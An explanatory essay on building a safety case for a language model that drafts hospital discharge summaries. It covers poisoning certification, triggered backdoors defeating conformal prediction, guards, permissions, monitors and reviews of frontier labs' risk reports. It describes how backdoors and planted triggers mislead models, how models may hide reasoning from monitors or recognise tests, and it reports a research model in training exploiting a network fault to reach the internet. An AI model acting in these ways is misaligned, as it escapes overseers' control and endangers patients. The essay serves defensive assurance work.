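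Fine-tuning many copies of a model takes less computation than training many models from scratch. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with one billion weights to vote on which software tool an agent should use. Each copy learned from a different 100 of 50,000 examples, and training and setting up all 500 took under two hours on one graphics processor. The vote chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to change the tool call, which is close to the most that 500 voters can guarantee. But each answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3. A hospital that could pay for the hardware could remove the delay by running the copies in parallel.

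Longer outputs are harder to certify because a change to one token affects all the later ones. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker had 20 copies of a model vote on each token of a chat answer. Plain voting could guarantee only about the first six tokens against any change when one example was poisoned, and less than one token on average when nine were. A discharge summary has around 400 tokens. Guarantees that rule out only a particular harmful phrase can reach further. Voting did much better than its guarantee against a real attack that poisoned a tenth of the data, reducing attack success from 48.9 to 5.7 percent in the worst case they tested.

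The hospital's supplier could divide its 100,000 letters in the same way and have the copies vote on each dose. But the copies would all start from the same Llama weights, so if Llama had a backdoor, they could all vote for the wrong dose. Each certificate also applies to only one input. A safe vote on last year's notes does not cover the same notes with a trigger added, so the copies would have to vote again on every patient's notes as they arrive. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

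### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a model chooses a patient's dose from four options and gives each a probability. The hospital takes 99 past cases and scores each by subtracting from 1 the probability the model gave to the right dose, so a high score means a bad miss. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. If that is 0.70, the set for a new patient contains every dose with a probability of at least 0.30. The guarantee is

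Pr(the set contains the right dose) ≥ 1 − α

where α, here 10 percent, is the error rate the hospital chose.

The proof assumes only that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the score is within the threshold and the right dose is in the set. The proof uses no fact about the model.

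A triggered input breaks that assumption. Suppose the model gives 5 mg a probability of 62 percent and 50 mg a probability of 33 percent. The set contains both doses, so a pharmacist can see that the case needs attention. With the trigger in the notes, the model gives 50 mg a probability of 97 percent, so the set contains only the wrong dose and looks more certain. None of the 99 past cases contained the trigger, so their scores don't show how the model behaves when it is present. If 200 of the year's 200,000 patients have triggered notes and the set is wrong for all of them, overall coverage falls only from 90 to 89.9 percent. Even if the past cases had included triggered notes at the same rate, the guarantee would apply only to the average across all cases, so it could hold even if the set were wrong for every triggered case.

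In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set thresholds for models that answered multiple-choice questions alone, then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage, the share of questions for which the prediction set contained the right answer, fell from 90 to 74 percent. In a combined system of four models, it fell from 87 to 47 percent on questions where the models were unsure. An attacker who targeted a tenth of the questions could sharply reduce coverage on those while overall coverage fell only from 90 to 86 percent.

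Hu and Su also tested a policy of acting when the set contains only one answer and asking a person otherwise. On questions where the invented conversation had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the combined system acted on the attacker's answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the largest single model they tried. A confident but false referral letter in a patient's notes might mislead a model in a similar way.

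Coverage can also fail without an attacker. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same. They changed only the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and how far the weights were compressed. With a target of 90 percent on one set of exam questions, coverage was 90.2 percent when the settings matched those used to choose the threshold. When they differed, coverage averaged 63.9 percent and fell to 50.8 percent in the worst case. The hospital would therefore have to choose a new threshold whenever its engineers compressed the model to save memory. Alternatively, it could calculate a threshold for every setting it might use and keep the most conservative one, but this would make the sets larger.

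*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for ordinary changes in the work by giving more weight to past prompts that resemble the new one. This improved coverage when the subject of the questions changed, so it could help when the hospital adds a ward. It offers little protection against an unknown trigger, because no past case shows what the model does when the trigger is present.

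### Rules and permissions

Guards guarantee less about the model than certificates do, but they are much easier to apply to a letter. Reese and colleagues consider no single safeguard sufficient, and advise organisations to combine checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring.

The simplest guard is a fixed rule in ordinary code. A dose check can read each drug, amount and frequency in the draft, compare them with the electronic prescription, and hold the draft if anything differs or if it can't read an entry. Unlike the model, this program is short enough to review line by line, so a reviewer can notice before a patient is harmed that it compares milligrams but ignores the word "weekly". A trigger in the ward notes has no effect on the check, as long as the check takes the prescription from a record that the attacker can't alter.

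A rule catches only the kind of fault its programmer had in mind. A dose check won't detect that the letter omits a follow-up scan, and few rules could test whether a paragraph describes a patient's illness fairly. Rules can also raise false alarms. If the dose check wrongly holds back 1 percent of sound drafts, pharmacists have 2,000 extra drafts to read each year, which takes about 170 hours.

Permissions limit what can happen after a bad output. The hospital can run the model under an account that reads one patient's notes and saves one draft, with no access to email, the internet or the prescribing system. If a backdoor then makes the model write a command to send the notes to a stranger, the command only appears as an odd sentence in the draft. This works even if nobody knows about the backdoor, but it depends on the software that enforces the permissions, and a capable agent may look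 for flaws in it.

### People and automated monitors

Human approval matters most just before a step that nobody can undo, such as sending a letter or changing a prescription. Its value depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. A hospital whose doctors approve letters drafted by a model can measure this by adding drafts with deliberately wrong doses to the doctors' queue, blocking those letters from being sent, and counting how many the doctors correct. If the count falls after a few months, the doctors have probably started to sign without reading. Showing the prescription beside each dose in the draft would make errors easier to spot.

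An automated monitor can check every output without tiring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that, for agents, one advanced AI typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes while working. If the monitor raises an alarm, it can block the action or alert a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

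*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, in practical settings, monitors that read a model's written reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. That advantage may be shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor in AISI's pre-release tests, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to. Because those models were explicitly instructed, the second finding doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still regards monitoring as useful.

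OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the trend to continue. Models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing anything down, and some later stages of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

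The hospital loses little from this, since its model writes a draft without showing any reasoning, and its monitor would compare that draft with the notes. If the monitor were also built on Llama, a backdoor in Llama could affect both, so the hospital should choose a model from another developer. The two still wouldn't be fully independent, because both read the same notes. When Hu and Su combined four models from different developers, the invented conversation misled them together, and the combination lost more coverage than three of the four did alone.

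A monitor needs a measured miss rate. AISI estimated the miss rate of its monitor for cheating by running it on examples that researchers had found by hand. Conformal methods can help set the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on detecting hallucinations, the share caught stayed roughly at the chosen target even when the mix of cases changed. Like any conformal method, this one requires a collection of real errors to set the threshold.

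### Combining a test result with a dose check

A guard can greatly reduce the testing the hospital needs. Its original claim allowed the model at most one seriously wrong dose in 100,000 drafts, and showing that by testing alone would take 300,000 clean summaries. The hospital can instead apply the limit to drafts that have passed the dose check. The rate of serious errors among all drafts that get through is then

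Pr(error gets through) = Pr(model makes an error) × Pr(check misses it, given that the model made it)

Suppose 30,000 test summaries contain no serious error. By the rule of three, the first factor is probably at most 1 in 10,000. If the check misses at most one error in ten, the product is probably at most 1 in 100,000, or two errors a year across the ten hospitals.

The second factor, the check's miss rate, is hard to establish because it has to apply to the errors this model makes, and the tests found none of those. If the check catches all 29 planted errors, its miss rate is probably below 10 percent, but only for errors of that kind. Suppose half of the model's own errors confuse "weekly" with "daily", and the check misses all of those and 5 percent of the rest. Its miss rate is then 52.5 percent, and about ten serious errors a year could get through instead of two.

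The hospital can approximate the model's own errors by provoking some. When the model assigns a small probability to a wrong dose, software can force it to choose that dose and then let it finish the letter. Drafts from a weaker version of the model would supply more errors. Errors from either source may not match those that will occur on the wards, but they are probably better guides than invented ones.

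Each of the two bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be only about 90 percent confident that both hold. To be 95 percent confident that both hold, it can require 97.5 percent confidence in each bound. That takes about 36,900 clean summaries instead of 30,000, and 36 planted errors caught instead of 29. The pharmacists would spend about 3,100 hours checking summaries, compared with 25,000 for the test without a dose check.

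This sum supports the error claim. The backdoor claim limits any trigger's success rate to 1 percent. If a backdoor worked every time and the check missed one wrong dose in ten, 10 percent of triggered drafts would get through, ten times that limit. Catching all of 299 planted errors would put the miss rate below 1 percent, but only for errors like the planted ones. An attacker who knew the check could choose an error that it always misses, such as the right dose in the medication list and a wrong one in the closing advice.

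The hospital can use ordinary code to insert the whole medication list from the prescribing record and to hold back any draft in which the model has written an amount or a frequency itself. This code is short and people can read it, so reviewers can look directly for ways around the check, such as a dose spelled out in words.

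## Weighing the evidence and deciding

The hospital must now decide whether its test results, scans, training records and dose check are enough. Other dangerous industries make such decisions with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

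### Claims, evidence and doubts

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this tool is safe enough to draft discharge summaries on the named wards for one year, if doctors sign them". They break it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and give the evidence for each. Doubts add up across the sub-claims. If the top claim depends on four sub-claims and each has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 percent.

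The writer also lists the doubts that would defeat each sub-claim. Some count directly against the claim, as when a pharmacist finds several seriously wrong doses in the test summaries. Others only weaken the support that the evidence gives the claim. For example, if the supplier trained the model on the test letters, the clean result is still accurate, but the hospital can no longer infer much from it about new patients. These doubts are easy to miss because no bad result reveals them.

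Anthropic found a gap in its own safeguards, which include filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Even a perfect measurement of how well the filters block dangerous requests would not have shown whether the chats that bypassed them were safe.

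Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many accidents happen when parts that each work correctly combine in a way nobody expected, often because the people assessing the system drew its boundary too narrowly. Suppose the hospital's software copies the medication list into a letter at noon and the doctor changes a dose at two. The model, the copying code and the prescribing record all worked properly, but the letter gives the old dose. The hospital's case therefore has to cover every step from the ward notes to the sent letter.

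### The hospital's completed case

Suppose the hospital has chosen the most cautious of the designs it considered. Ordinary code writes the medication and allergy lists, and a check holds back any draft in which the model has written a dose itself. An independent firm has repeated the supplier's fine-tuning from Meta's original file, and the hospital uses the resulting model. Its case might look like this:

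| Claim | Evidence | Strength | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one draft in 100,000 gets past the check with a seriously wrong dose | 36,900 summaries from the live wards without such an error, and a check that stopped all 36 errors the hospital provoked | Strong: 95 percent confidence in both results together | Next year's notes may differ, and the check may miss kinds of error nobody provoked |
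| Nobody planted a backdoor during fine-tuning | Repeated fine-tuning, and a comparison of the doses in all 100,000 training letters with their source notes | Fairly strong | Poisoned letters may teach something other than wrong doses |
| Llama itself has no backdoor that matters here | Clean scans, and assessors who found seven of ten practice backdoors | Weak | The backdoor may be unlike the practice ones, or impossible to find |
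| A backdoor could do only limited harm | Readable code for the two lists, an account that can only save drafts, and doctors who corrected nine in ten planted errors | Strong for the lists, moderate for the rest of the letter | The model may write bad advice in words, and doctors may stop reading |

The hospital can gather the evidence it needs for the claim about ordinary errors without anyone knowing how the model works. The wards across the ten hospitals produce 36,900 sets of notes in a little over two months, so the model can draft summaries alongside the doctors for that long before anyone relies on it.

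The original backdoor claim was that no trigger makes the model write a seriously wrong dose more than 1 percent of the time. The hospital can't establish that, however much scanning it does. It can support the more modest claim that somebody has checked the places where a backdoor was most likely to enter, that a search found none, and that a backdoor missed by both could put words in a draft but could not alter the two lists or do anything else.

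A rough calculation shows how much each part contributes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such models has a backdoor, half of them planted during fine-tuning and half already in the base model. If repeating the fine-tuning removes all the fine-tuning backdoors, the risk falls to 1 in 2,000. If the scanner can detect only half of the remaining kinds of backdoor, and misses 12 percent of those, a clean scan lowers the risk to about 1 in 3,600. The starting figure is a guess, so the hospital shouldn't put much weight on the result. The limits on what the model can do don't depend on that guess, so they are the most important part of this side of the case.

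### What aviation and medical regulators ask for

Regulators have faced similar decisions about simpler kinds of machine learning. Engineers trace each requirement for conventional aircraft software to the code that carries it out. They can't do this for a neural network, because no particular group of weights corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance, partly through work with the Swiss company Daedalean on a network that finds runways in camera images.

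An applicant first defines the conditions in which the component will work, such as daylight approaches to certain kinds of runway. It then has to show that the data cover those conditions and are correctly labelled. It also has to keep test data separate from training data and justify how it trained the network. Next, it tests the network on new data and on disturbed inputs. Finally, the applicant checks that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the version it trained, since compressing a network to fit a small computer can change its outputs.

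In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA still asks for explanations that suit the people who use and investigate the system. But it also expects that engineers may not be able to open the "black box" far enough. The applicant then has to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a monitor or a conventional backup. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly advise putting guards around a component that nobody can assure from the inside.

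The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA published its first formal proposal on the subject in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. A second proposal is planned to apply the approach to particular areas of aviation. It would be hard to show that the hospital's model meets the data requirements. The supplier can account for 100,000 discharge letters, but nobody outside Meta can show what was in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama.

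The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more heavily on results. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a specialist, whether a patient with diabetes needs to see one. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, the program detected 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5 percent of the others. It missed about one case in eight, which would be far too many for a dose check. But patients with a negative result are advised to return for another test in 12 months, so a miss usually delays treatment instead of preventing it.

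Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market by a less demanding route. The company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial on patients. The FDA's public list had about 1,250 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, most of which analyse medical images.

The FDA also lets companies plan for changes to a model. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a company can submit a plan describing the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance, which recommends that companies describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients and monitor the device after sale.

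The hospital might not be able to rely on the FDA at all. US law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and a tool that only drafts letters may not count as a medical device. In either case, the hospital itself would have to demand the evidence.

Both agencies accept a component whose internal workings nobody understands if the applicant specifies how it will be used, tests it on suitable data and controls later changes. These requirements are well suited to supporting the error claim but less useful for the backdoor claim, even though both agencies also ask about security.

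### METR's review of Anthropic

The most capable AI models pose a harder problem because their developers worry about catastrophes that sampling cannot measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a case about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low as of July.

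The argument has eight main claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Several others concern misalignment. Anthropic expects little harm from the kinds it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all its behaviour. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which resembles a backdoor except that nobody planted it. Anthropic admits that some forms of this may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The remaining claims concern safeguards, whether Anthropic has considered the right threats, and the risk that somebody deliberately misaligned a model.

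METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", partly because they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The hospital has the same difficulty when a scan finds nothing, but it can test the scanner on planted backdoors. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would have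 had too much confidence in the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had relied on limited model capabilities before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak and gave some weight to the model's weeks in use without a major incident.

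An argument from limited capabilities can be sound, because a model that can't carry out a long plan undetected can't do much harm that way, whatever its aims. But the argument stops holding when a more capable model arrives, and it may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much more access to internal data, examined the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

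The hospital's case also depends on what its model can't do. The model can't change a prescription because its account doesn't have permission, and a more capable replacement would use the same account. This protection would last longer than protection that relied on a lack of skill, but the hospital would have to review it if the new model were good at finding software flaws.

### OpenAI's safety cases

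OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation.

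OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now asks for stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, and requires a review before staff can use a model and another before release. OpenAI accepts that this slows releases.

Starting the safety case during training makes sense. That September, a research model still in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent the incident.

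OpenAI has committed itself to a form of argument by adopting safety cases. Outsiders would need to see the contents of those arguments to judge how good they are, and have so far seen little of them.

### Signs of a weak case

A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the serious dangers the case was meant to identify. Someone judging a safety case for an AI model can look for four weaknesses that are more specific.

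**Evidence that all fails for the same reason.** Two checks that each miss 10 percent of faults will together miss only 1 percent if they are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same faults. Anthropic gives four arguments against unnoticed, pervasive misalignment in its models, including its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests on the current ones. It treats each argument alone as showing at most that such misalignment is "unlikely", but concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". That conclusion requires the arguments to be at least partly independent. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would probably weaken the evidence from both the current tests and earlier models.

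According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI advises combining fixed tests, observation of real use and searches by adversarial AI agents, because together they are more convincing than any one alone. This is right to the extent that the methods make different mistakes. But if a model can recognize when it is being tested, that could affect both the fixed tests and the adversarial searches, so observation of real use has to count for more.

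In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any domain was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and all had answered no, the result would not rule out that one in six of their colleagues would say yes. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

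The gap can be harder to spot when a company reports a score. Caroline Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built. For instance, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need help.

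**No stated condition for withdrawal.** The hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the tool off. The limit in its claim is an average of two seriously wrong doses a year getting past the check. With a tool exactly at that limit, three or more would get past in about a third of years, and five or more in about one year in twenty. Stopping at three will sometimes mean withdrawing an acceptable tool, but waiting for five may expose patients to an unacceptable one for longer. Three seems the better choice when the hospital has the burden of proving that the tool is acceptable. Two errors should be enough if they share a ward code, a template or a date, because a trigger would produce that pattern. The hospital should also suspend the case after a new file of weights, a new ward or a change to the dose check, until somebody has repeated the relevant tests.

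**A reviewer without the access needed.** In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims. One is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

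These are useful questions, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before they talk substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

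Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms on which Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A favourable report from Apollo would therefore be evidence for the claims Apollo examined, but not evidence that OpenAI behaves well in general.

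### When to refuse

The hospital can reasonably use the model to draft summaries, based on the evidence in its table. Refusing to use it would also carry risk. If doctors who write summaries themselves get a dose seriously wrong once in 10,000 summaries, they make 20 such errors a year. The tool's limit allows two a year in the drafts, before any doctor has read them.

The answer changes if the supplier offers an agent that alters prescriptions by itself. The model could then change the prescriptions that readable code had protected, so the hospital could no longer claim that harm would be limited. Only the origin checks and scans would protect patients from a backdoor. An attacker who got the trigger into a standard template could reach about 550 patients on the first day. The average harm looks small next to the ordinary errors, at about 0.06 patients a year, but that figure assumes 200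 triggered patients a year and a 1 in 3,600 chance of a backdoor, which started from a guess. The hospital should refuse the agent unless a pharmacist approves each change before it takes effect.

The hospital should also refuse the drafting tool if the supplier won't provide the training letters or let anyone repeat the fine-tuning, unless another supplier's model or Meta's own model can do the job. It should refuse if nobody on duty has the authority to switch the tool off. If part of the case depends on evidence the hospital's own assessor was not allowed to see, the hospital should treat that part as missing and decide on the rest.
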